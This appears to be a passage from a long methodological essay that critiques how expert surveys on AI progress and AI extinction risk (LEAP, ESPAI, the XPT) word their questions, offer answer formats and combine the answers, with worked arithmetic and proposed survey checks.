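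In the first version of their report, dated November 10, 2025, Murphy and colleagues wrote that the average expert saw "a 23% chance" that the rapid scenario would be the closest match. They cited this as evidence that experts expect slower progress than AI company leaders do.

A forecast of a vote share differs from a probability of rapid progress, because a vote share is a quantity that a forecaster can be more or less sure of, while rapid progress is an event. Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, uses the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull as an example. If a survey asks what percentage of volcanologists will say in 2050 that it has erupted again, the share will be close to either 0% or 100%, because volcanologists notice eruptions. Bouchard argues that someone who thinks an eruption is 51% likely should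 answer 100%, and someone who thinks it is 49% likely should answer 0%. Neither answer is the person's probability of an eruption. Similarly, someone who forecasts that Joe Biden will win 55% of the vote could put his chance of winning the election at 70% or 90%.

Whether 100% is the best answer about the volcano depends on how the survey scores answers. If the penalty is proportional to the size of the error, the best answer is the median of the possible shares, which is 100% for someone who thinks an eruption is 51% likely. If the penalty is the square of the error, the best answer is the average, 0.51 × 100% + 0.49 × 0% = 51%, which equals the probability of an eruption.

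LEAP scores point estimates by squared error, so the report's original wording would have been right if the panelists of 2030 were certain to agree and to be correct. That assumption is reasonable for volcanologists judging whether a volcano has erupted, but not for experts choosing among three long descriptions of AI.

titotal gives an example with a panel of 57 people. A forecaster thinks there is a 23% chance that progress is rapid, in which case 49 of them will say so, and a 77% chance that it isn't, in which case 13 will mistakenly say it was.

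- Under squared error the best answer is the average, 0.23 × 49 + 0.77 × 13 = 21.3 people, or 37% of the panel.
- Under absolute error the best answer is the median, 13 people, or 23% of the panel.

The figures titotal gives, 20 and 11 people, are slightly too low. The second answer, 13, is the number of people who would be wrong, so it matches the forecaster's 23% chance of rapid progress only by coincidence. It would still be the best answer under absolute error if the forecaster put that chance at 40%.

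The calculation also works in reverse. Let p be the chance of rapid progress, a the share of the panel that would say "rapid" if it happened, and b the share that would say so if it didn't. The expected share is p × a + (1 − p) × b, so an expected share of 23% implies

p = (23% − b) / (a − b).

| Share saying "rapid" if it happens | Share saying "rapid" if it doesn't | Implied chance of rapid progress |
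|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 80% | 10% | 19% |
| 60% | 0% | 38% |
| 60% | 20% | 8% |

The shares in titotal's example, 86% and 23%, imply a chance of roughly zero. The published 23% is compatible with all of these beliefs, because the survey didn't ask panelists how reliable they thought the panel would be.

Few respondents probably made this calculation. The question and its scenarios filled three and a half pages, with no reminder of the question at the end. titotal suspects that many people gave the probability they attached to each scenario, and at least one respondent, a superforecaster, has said publicly that they did. LEAP's panelists had also misread an earlier question, about AI in classrooms, which Murphy and colleagues dropped from their analysis because respondents interpreted it in opposite ways.

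By December 2, 2025, the institute had reworded the report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. It made the same change to *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum. That month, Wladawsky-Berger (2025) still summarized the report using the old version, writing that the average expert sees "only a 23% chance" of rapid progress.

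The correction makes the report match the question, but it can't show which question people had in mind when they answered. titotal accepts that this affects one of the 18 questions and that other evidence supports the report's main findings. For example, the experts forecast that white-collar employment will grow by 2% by 2030, which suggests that they expect less change than company leaders do.

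### Why ask for other people's answers?

In the discussion under Bouchard's post, Murphy explained that asking about the panel's vote made it possible to reward accuracy. A forecast of the vote can be scored against the count, but a forecast of the scenario itself might have no agreed outcome, because people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true.

Murphy also cited earlier research on reciprocal scoring, a method that Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Reciprocal Scoring* for questions whose answers nobody will be able to check. Organizers divide forecasters into two groups, and each person predicts the other group's median forecast. In a randomized experiment on questions that could be checked, these forecasters were as accurate as people scored against the real outcomes. Both groups did better than a control group with no incentive to be accurate.

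The method can fail because three forecasters who win a prize whenever their answers match can all write zero and collect it. Karger and colleagues show that this strategy no longer works if the others know that at least one forecaster will always work hard on the question. Forecasters who expect the other group to be too optimistic will also adjust their own answers to match, so Karger and colleagues recommend using forecasters with strong track records.

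LEAP's scenario question differs from reciprocal scoring in two ways. Reciprocal scoring asks forecasters to predict other people's probabilities, while LEAP asked panelists to predict how others would vote among three scenarios, so their answers are vote shares rather than probabilities. LEAP also chose most of its experts for their knowledge of AI, economics or policy rather than their forecasting record, so a panelist could reasonably expect the experts' votes to be biased.

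Panelists may also misjudge their colleagues' views. Of 671 AI researchers asked in the 2023 ESPAI survey how much they disagreed with the typical researcher about the timing of HLMI, only 10% said "a lot". Yet Grace and colleagues found that forecast dates varied widely. If some of the other 90% misjudged how typical their views were, they would also misjudge how their colleagues would vote.

Ezra Karger, another member of the LEAP team, told titotal that asking about the panel is useful because it separates a stubborn respondent's personal view from the group's. titotal replied that one question can't separate them, because an answer of 50% could come from someone who trusts the panel and gives rapid progress a 50% chance, or from someone who thinks the panelists will choose at random.

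The Forecasting Research Institute did better with LEAP's spring 2026 question about artificial general intelligence, which asked for the probability that a majority of panelists will agree that such a system exists. A majority vote is an event, so the answer is a real probability and the institute can still score it. In titotal's example, the chance that more than half of the panel says "rapid" is 23%, because only the outcome with 49 votes has a majority. But the answer still combines a forecaster's beliefs about AI with their beliefs about the panel. If the panel might split evenly, the answer could be far from the probability of the underlying event.

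Some survey questions are meant to measure the panel's opinion. LEAP also asked what percentage of its experts would call hallucination, shallow reasoning and other weaknesses serious limitations of AI in 2030. A forecast of that percentage answers the question directly, as long as the report presents it as a forecast of opinion.

### The floor under the slowest scenario

Bouchard originally objected that there was no option below the slow scenario, which already includes robots that can load a dishwasher and AI that can write songs as good as a major label's. Someone who expected AI to stall in 2025 would have to predict votes for a world with much more progress than they expected. Bouchard would have made stagnation, or modest improvement, the lowest scenario.

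Murphy replied that people choose the *best match*, so "slow" also covers anything slower, and agreed that the report should have said so. Adding scenarios would make the survey longer and the answers worse. Panelists can express much lower expectations in other LEAP questions, such as the one about AI's impact on society. Murphy also said that some people thought AI had already reached the slow scenario.

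Bouchard worried that a high floor acts as an anchor. Calling a scenario "slow" implies that respondents should expect at least that much progress, and adding "best match" doesn't change that. The tendency to give each scenario an equal share could also matter, since leaving out a fourth, slower scenario would raise the forecasts for the other three.

The evidence on whether the floor was too high is mixed. Bouchard pointed out in December 2025 that forecasters on the website Metaculus did not expect a reliable, general household robot until mid-2032. But that robot would have to do more than LEAP's, which needs a predictable home and occasional help. For software, the floor soon looked low. Handling about half of all eight-hour jobs is roughly what METR calls a 50% time horizon of eight hours, and the model that Cotra described in March 2026 had already reached about 12 hours. Benchmark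 tasks are tidier than freelance work, but by spring AI had, at least in this respect, reached a scenario that some readers had found ambitious in November.

None of this measures the size of the anchoring effect. Measuring it would take a split ballot in which half the panel also saw a stagnation scenario. If the added scenario had no effect, the expected share for "rapid" would be the same in both halves.

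### Checks before the survey goes out

A survey writer can catch most of these problems with a few tests that need little or no extra data.

- Write the headline first. Fill in an invented answer, such as 23%, and write the sentence that the report would print. If the sentence says "chance" and the question says "percent of panelists", one of them has to change.
- Answer the question as people with known beliefs. Try someone who is 49% sure of the event and someone who is 51% sure, as in the volcano example, and someone who thinks nothing will change. If the first two give 0% and 100%, the question isn't measuring a probability. If the third has no sensible answer, the options need a lower floor.
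- Work out which answers should imply others. HLMI should not come before FAOL if occupations are made of tasks. Put both definitions to a few people in an interview and ask those who reverse the order to explain why. Their explanations will show whether they read the words differently or hadn't noticed the connection.
- Ask pilot respondents to restate the question in their own words after they have answered it. This matters most when pages of description come between the question and the answer box, and repeating the question beside the box costs one line.
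- Change one thing at a time. ESPAI could separate its three differences by crossing them: tasks or occupations, with or without the instruction about disruption, with or without the specific jobs first. That makes eight versions. With the 2,488 people who answered about HLMI or FAOL in 2023, each version would get about 311 respondents, but each of the three comparisons would still use everyone, with 1,244 people on each side.
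- If the survey has to ask about a panel's vote, ask for the respondent's own view as well. titotal suggests asking for the probability of each scenario, the probability that each will be the panel's most common choice, and the share of the panel that would recognize each scenario if it happened. The institute could score the second answer in 2030, and the first would tell readers what they wanted to know in the first place.

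## Catastrophic risk: percentages, odds and degrees of harm

Surveys about catastrophe need definitions as careful as those in surveys about automation. They are also difficult because many respondents think the right answer is a very small number, and hardly anyone has practice with such numbers.

### Five percent or one in 15 million

The XPT's organizers also put the main risk questions to 912 college graduates, to compare their superforecasters and experts with ordinary people. The graduates' median probability was 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both numbers lay between the superforecasters' (1% and 0.38%) and the experts' (6% and 3%). In Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger says he first wondered whether asking random people online would have been enough.

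The organizers then surveyed the same people again, this time showing them ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing on tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). The graduates estimated each risk by filling in the X in "a 1-in-X chance".

| Median answers, by 2100 | As a percentage | As "1 in X", after the examples | Percentage answer ÷ odds answer |
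|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The graduates' view of AI's share of the extinction risk hardly changed with the question format. Their estimate for extinction by AI was 40% of their estimate for extinction from any cause in the percentage format, and 50% in the odds format. As in the experiment with investment returns, changing the format affected relative estimates much less than absolute ones.

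The lower numbers could also be wrong. The graduates' second answer, 1 in 15 million, covers every cause of extinction, but the XPT's superforecasters put extinction from natural causes alone at 0.0043%, or 1 in 23,000, which is about 650 times higher. Either the superforecasters greatly overestimated natural risks such as asteroids, or the graduates' answer was far too low.

### Three changes at once

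The odds question differed from the percentage question in notation, examples and the range of numbers that were easy to write. Any of these could have lowered the answers.

People mostly see percentages in settings such as elections, where the numbers run from about 5 to 95, and "1 in X" odds in settings such as lotteries. Someone who thinks an outcome is possible but very unlikely may write 1% in one format and one in a million in the other. As an example of how loosely people attach numbers to such feelings, Karger cites Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission. A New York Times journalist asked Khan about the chance that AI will cause human extinction. In Karger's paraphrase, Khan said she preferred to be an optimist, and when the journalist asked if that meant zero, she answered, "Not zero. Maybe like 15%."

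The examples show people how small a probability can be, but they also hint at what kind of answer to give. In a follow-up, the researchers removed the rarest events from the list, and several people chose the lowest number still on it. Karger thinks these people may either be badly calibrated or be choosing the lowest number listed to convey that the risk is very low.

The range matters because the format affects how easily people can type very small risks. A percentage box may accept 0.000007%, but respondents have to count the zeros after the decimal point. In the odds format, they can make the risk ten times smaller by adding one zero.

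A fourth difference is that everyone answered in percentages first, so some of the drop could come from thinking about the question a second time.

A new sample and a crossed design would separate the effects of notation, examples and permitted range. Half the respondents answer in percentages and half in odds. Within each half, a third see no examples, a third see examples no rarer than 1 in 100, and a third see examples down to 1 in 10 million. Half of each of those groups may write any number, and the other half must write either zero or at least 1%. With 912 people, each of the 12 versions gets 76, but the comparisons of notation and range still have 456 on each side, and each set of examples has 304. If people's answers typically differ from the average by a factor of 1,000, the experiment could detect an effect as small as threefold, far below a factor of 600,000.

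If the notation lowers answers, odds will produce lower answers than percentages even without examples. If the examples lower them, answers in percentages will also fall when people see examples of rare events. If people are choosing the lowest number shown, the lowest answers will be close to the probability of the rarest example in each set.

The same people should also estimate some risks that have death records, because otherwise the experiment shows only whether answers change, not whether they become more accurate. Rodriguez tried one such question during the interview, first guessing that the chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was less than one in a million. After Karger mentioned the figure for lightning, Rodriguez raised the guess to 1 in 70,000, much closer to the true figure of about 1 in 50,000. That's one person and one question, but it shows that a list of rare events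 doesn't have to lower every answer.

Whoever writes the list of example risks also has to choose its time units. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, put the annual risk of dying in a flood in the United States at 1 in 8 million. Over an 80-year life, that is about 1 in 100,000. Either figure is a fair example, but if people give estimates close to the rarest risk listed, using the annual figure could make their estimates of extinction risk 80 times lower. The lifetime figure is a better match for a question about the period up to 2100.

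### Would experts move as far?

Question format may have less effect on people who have thought about these risks for years. In the discussion under *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, a Forecasting Research Institute employee, writing in a personal capacity, argued that most of the XPT's experts already had well-considered views, so the format had less room to affect them. Grace and colleagues similarly suggest that expertise and quantitative training might make the AI researchers in ESPAI less susceptible. They add that the respondents who had thought more about AI risk gave higher numbers, and so would be unlikely to give radically lower ones after seeing more examples.

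That last step is weak because people who think the risk is high have more reason to spend time thinking about it, so the pattern could appear even if all of them were easy to sway. The evidence is better for the superforecasters. Their median probability of extinction by AI before the end of 2030 was 0.0001%, or one in a million, so they were willing to write tiny percentages without prompting. Their 0.38% for 2100 might still change if they were shown a list of rare events.

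Another commenter in the forum discussion pointed out that the public's answers fell by six orders of magnitude, so the superforecasters' and experts' answers could fall a long way and still fall by less. If odds and examples lowered the superforecasters' answers by a factor of 1,000 and the experts' by 10,000, the superforecasters' figure for AI would become 1 in 260,000 and the experts' 1 in 330,000, and nobody would cite either as a reason for alarm. When Karger spoke to Rodriguez in 2024, the institute had not yet tried the odds format on either group.

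Experts' long-range forecasts also can't soon be checked against outcomes, as their short-range forecasts can. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that strong believers in AI risk made particularly extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. They suggest that forecasters look for evidence that confirms their views when there is little risk of embarrassing feedback. Question format probably shifts forecasts more easily when no outcome will ever contradict them.

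*Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* (Forecasting Research Institute and Morris, 2023) sets out the institute's plans for studying low probabilities. People often treat a very unlikely event as impossible, but give it too much weight once someone makes them think about it, so asking changes the answer. The plans included testing whether top forecasters contradict themselves about tiny probabilities, and asking only whether a risk is higher or lower than a known one, such as being struck by lightning.

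By September 2024, Pavel Atanasov was leading a large experiment on low and moderate probabilities. Karger said that after a few hundred people had submitted forecasts, some ways of asking were producing more accurate answers than others, but warned that this might not hold up.

Simulated worlds could also supply the missing answers. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, propose using them to train people to judge probabilities below 1%. Organizers could replay the same saved turn of a game such as Freeciv 100,000 times and count how often a civilization collapses. The count would show whether the probability was closer to 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 50,000, which can't be measured for human extinction.

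### One probability, or a share of 100%

ESPAI's 2023 round asked about catastrophe in two formats. One question asked directly for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The other asked respondents to assume that HLMI will exist at some point and to divide 100% among possible long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as the example of the worst category.

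| | Direct question | Share given to the worst class |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,321 | 2,704 |
| Median | 5% | 5% |
| Mean | 16.2% | 9% |
| Average of the higher half of answers | 27% to 32% | 13% to 18% |

The last row is calculated from the two above it. Half the people answering the direct question gave 5% or less, so they contribute between 0 and 2.5 points to the mean of 16.2%. The other half contribute the remaining 13.7 to 16.2 points, and because they are half the sample, their average answer is twice that. The same arithmetic on the worst class gives the other range. The median answer was the same in both formats, but the more worried half gave answers roughly twice as high, on average, when asked directly.

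Grace and colleagues take the similar medians as a sign that respondents mostly understood "extremely bad" to mean extinction or disempowerment. The means are hard to square with this. Extinction is one extremely bad outcome, and most people should consider extinction by AI more likely if they assume that HLMI will exist. The "extremely bad" class should therefore get at least as much probability as the direct question, but its mean was seven points lower. A few respondents may not regard disempowerment as extremely bad, or may think that weaker AI is more dangerous than HLMI, but these views are unusual.

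The tendency toward equal shares can't explain the gap either, because it would raise a small share. A more likely cause is that some people answer 50% to mean "no idea", as in the life-expectancy surveys. Given five classes, the same people might put 20% in each. If a fifth of respondents answered both questions this way, the direct question's mean would be six points higher than the sharing question's (0.2 × 30), and the medians could still match. Each participant answered the sharing question and one question about extinction, so the raw data would show how many people gave the worst class a lower probability than extinction, and how many of those had answered 50% for extinction.

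Medians can also hide change over time. Between 2022 and 2023 the mean share for the worst class fell from 14% to 9%, and the proportion of people who gave it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%, but the median barely changed. A median of 5% also doesn't show that one respondent in ten gave the worst class at least 25%.

This also bears on the graduates' odds. If everyone who answered 5% or less to ESPAI's direct question really meant something like one in 15 million, the median would drop sharply, but the mean would fall by at most 2.5 points, to 13.7%. The mean is high because some people gave large numbers, and a format that only helps people express tiny ones wouldn't change those answers. It is unknown whether examples of rare events would also sway people who say 30%.

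### Loss of control, and a hundred years

ESPAI had two other versions of its extinction question, and assigned each participant one of the three at random.

| Stated cause of extinction or similar disempowerment | People | Median | Mean | Mean in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Future AI advances" | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 15.7% |
| "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 20.5% |
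| "Future AI advances", "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | Not asked |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI could destroy humanity; people could also use it to build weapons, for example. The probability for loss of control therefore can't exceed the probability for AI advances in general, but the answers for loss of control were higher in both years. In 2023 the gap in means was 3.2 points, and random assignment alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. Naming a mechanism probably makes the outcome easier to imagine. Respondents who get the general wording have to think of the mechanisms themselves, and may not think of many.

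The medians make the difference in answers look larger than it is. Answers bunch at round numbers, so a median tends to jump straight from 5% to 10%. About 51% of the people asked about loss of control gave at least 10%. If two in every hundred people asked had said 5% instead, the median would have been below 10%.

Adding "within the next 100 years" lowered the mean by 1.8 points, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about 9% of the time. Taken at face value, the means imply that 89% of the risk falls within the next century. Respondents may believe this. The survey's combined forecast puts HLMI well within that period, and anyone who expects the danger to come with HLMI and be settled soon after has little reason to answer differently when the question has a 100-year limit.

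It could also mean that people form an impression of how dangerous AI is and report it regardless of the time limit. A hundred-year limit is too long to distinguish between these explanations. A ten-year limit would be a better test, because almost everyone who noticed it would have to change their answer.

In the XPT, time limits made an enormous difference:

| Median probability of extinction by AI | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
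|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

The period up to 2100 was about nine times as long as the period up to 2030, but the experts thought extinction 150 times as likely in it, and the superforecasters 3,800 times. Both groups therefore expected the danger to grow. However, each forecaster gave probabilities for all three dates, and someone who sees three dates in a row knows that the answers should differ. ESPAI's respondents each saw only one version of the question, and they might be just as sensitive to time if they had other dates to compare.

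### How many deaths count

The XPT defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a population of fewer than 5,000. With 8 billion people alive, a catastrophe would mean at least 800 million deaths, and extinction would mean fewer than one survivor for every 1.6 million people.

| Median probability by 2100 | Catastrophe | Extinction | Extinction ÷ catastrophe |
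|---|---|---|---|
| Any cause, experts | 20% | 6% | 30% |
| Any cause, superforecasters | 9% | 1% | 11% |
| AI, experts | 12% | 3% | 25% |
| AI, superforecasters | 2.1% | 0.38% | 18% |

The gap between the two groups varies with the cause and severity of the outcome. For all causes together, the experts' risk estimates were about twice as high as the superforecasters' for catastrophe and six times as high for extinction. For AI, they were about six times as high for catastrophe and eight times as high for extinction.

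Each threshold gives one point on a curve showing the probability that at least a given share of humanity dies, so two thresholds leave most of the curve unknown. For example, two forecasters could both give AI a 12% chance of causing a catastrophe and a 3% chance of causing extinction, which leaves 9% for disasters in between. If one thinks those disasters would kill about 15% of humanity and the other thinks about 90%, the expected loss is 0.09 × 15% + 3% = 4.4% of humanity for the first and 0.09 × 90% + 3% = 11.1% for the second. The two answers also don't cover disasters that kill 5% of humanity, which would be worse than either World War.

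Vasco Grilo, in a comment on the post by Forecasting Research Institute and Morris, suggested asking about intermediate levels, with 10% of humanity surviving, then 1%, and so on. Grilo guesses that many people who answer the extinction question are picturing losses of 99% to 99.99%. A loss of 99.99% would leave 800,000 people alive, 160 times the XPT's limit for extinction. If Grilo is right, the extinction figures are too high for the event the XPT defined, and intermediate questions would lower them by letting forecasters count near-extinctions separately.

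Deaths are also an incomplete measure of harm from AI. If AI systems took permanent control of the world without killing anyone, that would count as severe disempowerment under ESPAI's wording but would meet neither of the XPT's thresholds. ESPAI's 5% and the XPT experts' 3% are therefore forecasts of different outcomes, and they also differ in their deadlines and respondents.

The institute later ran a project with 22 people who held strong views on AI. The concerned group gave a 25% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.1%. Both groups then forecast a wider set of bad outcomes over the next 1,000 years, which included AI causing extinction and AI cutting the population by half or more along with a large drop in wellbeing. The concerned group gave these outcomes a 40% chance and the sceptics gave them 30%.

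Karger concludes from this, in the interview by Rodriguez and Harris, that the two sides disagree mostly about *when* AI will be dangerous. That is plausible, but the questions differ in both the deadline and how severe the harm must be. A sceptic who thinks AI could do terrible damage but could never kill the last few thousand people would also move from 0.1% to a much higher figure. Asking about the wider set of outcomes by 2100, or about extinction within 1,000 years, would show how much each change contributes.

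### Lists with more low options than high ones

Some questionnaires offer a list of probabilities instead of a blank box. One online survey about existential catastrophe from AI had 33 options: 0.0001%, 0.001%, 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.5%, every whole number from 1% to 9%, and every multiple of five from 10% to 100%. Fourteen options were below 10% and two were above 90%. Someone who had run a similar survey with a blank box objected that this list would lead respondents to think low answers are normal. The low options also came first, and the critic had to scroll down three pages to find 65%.

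The middle option on the list is 20%. Respondents who assume that the middle represents an average opinion would choose 20% from this list but 50% on a slider from 0 to 100.

The crowding at the bottom is useful because the step from 0.1% to 0.001% is a hundredfold change in risk, which a list of whole percentages would hide. A respondent who believes the risk is one in a million would have to choose between 0%, which would mean the event is impossible, and 1%, which overstates the risk by a factor of 10,000. Mellers told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that probability scales with too few categories make geopolitical forecasts less accurate, and that the beliefs they discard are those of the best forecasters. Jeffrey Friedman, who worked on the same research, added that precision improved accuracy especially for very rare events.

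But the argument for fine steps also applies at the top of the scale. Someone who gives catastrophe a 96% chance thinks avoiding it is 40 times as likely as someone who gives it 99.9%, yet on the 33-option list both would have to choose between 95% and 100%. A symmetrical list would pair each low option with a high one, such as 0.1% with 99.9%, and put 50% in the middle. It would look odd to most respondents, who will never need 99.9999%, but it would let them express small probabilities without suggesting that they should.

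Another option, which Stan Pinsent proposed in a comment to the Forecasting Research Institute, is to have respondents first pick a tenfold band, such as 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, and then choose a number inside it. This spares them from counting zeros. But the survey designers still have to decide how many bands to offer and where they stop, and a list of bands that all lie below 1 in 10 is as skewed toward low probabilities as the 33 options were.

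A blank box that converts between percentages and odds avoids the list. The respondent types 0.1%, the screen shows "1 in 1,000" beside it, and the respondent can change the number before moving on. Some people will see that 1% means 1 in 100 and decide that this is far more than they meant. Others will type 1 in 30 million, see 0.000003%, and realize that they have rated extinction by AI as a hundred times less likely than being killed by lightning.

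## Combining answers from different formats and reporting them

A survey that asks its question in several formats collects several sets of answers, but most readers want one forecast. To produce one, analysts usually fit a curve to each person's answers, combine the curves of different people, and then combine the formats. Adamczewski redid each step with several methods on the raw answers from the 2023 ESPAI, so we can see which choices change the result.

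### A curve through three points

Each ESPAI respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The raw median is enough to show what the fixed-years half thought about 2043, and fitting a curve would only add assumptions. Curves are needed to combine or compare answers that differ in format or year. The two halves of the sample used different formats, the HLMI and FAOL questions offered different years, and "in 20 years" meant 2036 in the first round and 2043 in the third.

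Grace and colleagues fitted gamma curves, which have two adjustable numbers, one for shape and one for scale. Such a curve can pass through two of a respondent's points but will usually miss the third. For example, the median FAOL answers in the fixed-probabilities half were 40 years for 10%, 70 for 50% and 100 for 90%. The gamma curve through the last two gives only a 4% chance by 40 years, because the three answers are evenly spaced and a gamma curve always has a longer tail on the late side.

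The analyst then needs a rule for choosing the least bad curve. Grace and colleagues minimized the squared differences between the stated and fitted probabilities. By that measure, turning someone's 50% into 60% is about as bad as turning 90% into 99.98%, since both miss by about ten points. But the second error misrepresents the person's belief far more, because it turns a 1 in 10 chance that the event is still to come into 1 in 5,000. Adamczewski found that this second error had happened to a respondent who put the 90% point 150 years away. In the worst fits, the curve matched two points and badly missed the third, which was always the 10% or the 90% point.

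One repair is to minimize the log loss, which for a stated probability p and a fitted probability q is

−[p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q)].

Compared with the loss from a perfect fit, the error at 90% then costs about 26 times as much as the error at 50%. Another repair is to drop the gamma family. Adamczewski used curves built by interpolation, which pass through all three points exactly. (The method behind them is proprietary, but the fitted curves are public.)

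Neither repair changed the pooled forecast much. Adamczewski estimates that the squared-error rule fit more than 15% of the data extremely poorly, and does not fully understand why the pooled forecast hardly moved. Part of the reason is probably that averaging shrinks the errors. If the rule turns a 90% probability into nearly 100% for 15% of respondents, the average probability rises by only about 1.5 points, even if all the errors fall on the same year.

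The choice of curve matters more for dates that nobody was asked about. The published FAOL curve reaches 80% in the year 2843, a date that depends heavily on how slowly the fitted tails rise.

### From many curves to one

An analyst can combine people's probabilities for a given year, or their years for a given probability. Taking the mean of the years doesn't work, because dates have no upper limit and some respondents answered "never", which ESPAI recorded as 100 million years. The mean number of years until FAOL is 10% likely is about 508,000, while the median is 40.

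One prominent recommendation for combining probabilities is the geometric mean of odds. The analyst turns each probability p into odds, p / (1 − p), multiplies the odds of all n people together and takes the nth root, then converts the result back into a probability. This method is attractive because it gives more weight to extreme answers than the ordinary mean does. If two people say 1% and 10%, the ordinary mean is 5.5% and the geometric mean of odds gives 3.2%. If the first person says 0.1% instead, the ordinary mean only falls to 5.05%, while the geometric mean of odds gives 1.0%.

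This method fails on ESPAI's data. Many people gave exactly 0% or 100%, and many fitted curves come close enough that the computer rounds them to those values. A single zero makes the whole product zero, so one respondent who is certain can determine the result whatever the others answered. If another respondent is certain of the opposite, the result is undefined.

The analyst can replace extreme answers with a less extreme limit (winsorizing), but the result then depends heavily on the limit chosen. Suppose one person says 0% and another says 10%. The geometric mean of their odds corresponds to a probability of 3.2% if the 0% is treated as 1%, and 1.0% if it is treated as 0.1%. Adamczewski found that for HLMI and FAOL, the ordinary mean of probabilities roughly matches the geometric mean of odds after answers below 10% are raised to 10% and answers above 90% are lowered to 90%. Distrusting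 extreme answers that much would be strange, given that the survey asked half its respondents for the years by which the probability would reach 10% and 90%.

This leaves the mean and the median of the probabilities. The median gives the same curve whether the analyst combines probabilities or years. Adamczewski suspected that this was a theorem without having a proof, but the proof is short. Take an odd number of people whose curves rise steadily. Their median probability for 2050 is at least 30% exactly when more than half of them give 2050 at least 30%. Those are the same people whose own 30% year is 2050 or earlier, so the median 30% year is also 2050 or earlier. (With an even number of people, averaging the two middle answers can open a small gap.)

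For HLMI, FAOL and the four individual occupations, the median curve starts below the mean curve and later overtakes it. In the early years, most people give low probabilities and a few high ones pull the mean up. Later, the reverse happens. The two curves differ most for FAOL, where the answers for 2080 and 2100 form one cluster near 0% and another near 100%.

The median is a poor summary of answers that fall into two clusters. If 55 people out of 100 say 2% and the other 45 say 95%, the median is 2% and the mean is 44%. If six of the 55 switch to 95%, the median jumps to 95%, while the mean rises only to 49%. The mean is also the right probability for a reader who thinks one of the experts is correct but has no idea which. Adamczewski chose the median for convenience and reports "very low" confidence that it improves on the mean. For opinions as split as ESPAI's, the mean looks like the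 better default.

### One forecast for tasks and occupations

Grace and colleagues give the two date formats equal weight in each published curve, but report HLMI and FAOL separately. Adamczewski also pooled HLMI and FAOL, resampling the smaller FAOL group so that each question gets half the weight.

| Curve | Method | 20% by | 50% by | 80% by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Gamma curves, mean of probabilities | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
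| FAOL | Gamma curves, mean of probabilities | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both pooled | Interpolated curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(The 50% date for FAOL is six years earlier than the 2116 that Grace and colleagues published.)

The pooled curve reaches 80% in 2103, earlier than either the HLMI or the FAOL curve, which no average of the two could do. This happens because switching from the mean to the median makes the curve steeper. Averaging the two published curves gives a 20% chance by about 2037 (31% for HLMI and 10% for FAOL) and a 65% chance by 2110 (80% and 50%). The switch to the median, which is the choice Adamczewski is least sure about, therefore moves the 20% date by 11 years.

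The argument for pooling is that readers will remember only one number, and if a survey's organizers publish two, people will pick the one they like. Adamczewski checked the first 20 works that Google Scholar listed as citing the 2024 preprint. Seven gave a figure for HLMI or FAOL. Six of those gave only HLMI, the earlier forecast, and the seventh gave both. Seven is a small sample, but if each of the six had picked one of the two figures with equal probability, the chance of all six picking HLMI would have been 1 in 64.

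The argument against pooling is that HLMI and FAOL may be different events and nobody answered a question about "all tasks or occupations", so the pooled date may not be a forecast of anything. Adamczewski replies that anyone who objects to pooling on principle should also object when Grace and colleagues pool the two date formats. But the cases differ because the date formats describe one event in the same words. Averaging them is therefore a reasonable way to deal with an error of unknown direction.

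It seems better to pool answers across the date formats but not across the two milestones, and to report both dates in one sentence: 2047 if the question is about tasks, and 2116 if it is about occupations. A writer could still quote only one date, but would have to cut the other from the sentence.

Whichever pooled line a survey publishes, it should also show how widely individual forecasts differ. Earlier ESPAI charts included a 95% bootstrap confidence interval, which shows how much the pooled line might have moved with a different sample of researchers. The band is narrow because the survey has so many respondents, and a casual reader could mistake this for agreement among them. Adamczewski notes that a band containing 95% of the individual curves would cover nearly the whole chart.

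The reanalysis instead shades the middle half of the curves, which runs from a 1% to a 60% chance for 2048 and from 25% to 100% for 2103. Some of this width comes from differences between question versions, not between people. Murphy and colleagues attribute roughly half the total variation in LEAP's forecasts to differences between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty.

### When the event may never happen

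LEAP's question about artificial general intelligence has two parts, so each person's two answers need to be combined. The experts' median answers were an 80% chance that it happens before 2100 and, if it does, a 50% chance that it happens by 2050. Multiplying these medians gives a 40% chance by 2050, and the overall chance reaches 50% around 2057.

That calculation treats the median probability and the median year as if one person had given both. It gives the wrong result for the two invented three-person panels below.

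| | Chance it happens before 2100 | Chance by 2050 if it happens | Overall chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel A, first person | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| Panel A, second person | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Panel A, third person | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| Panel B, first person | 80% | 90% | 72% |
| Panel B, second person | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Panel B, third person | 40% | 20% | 8% |

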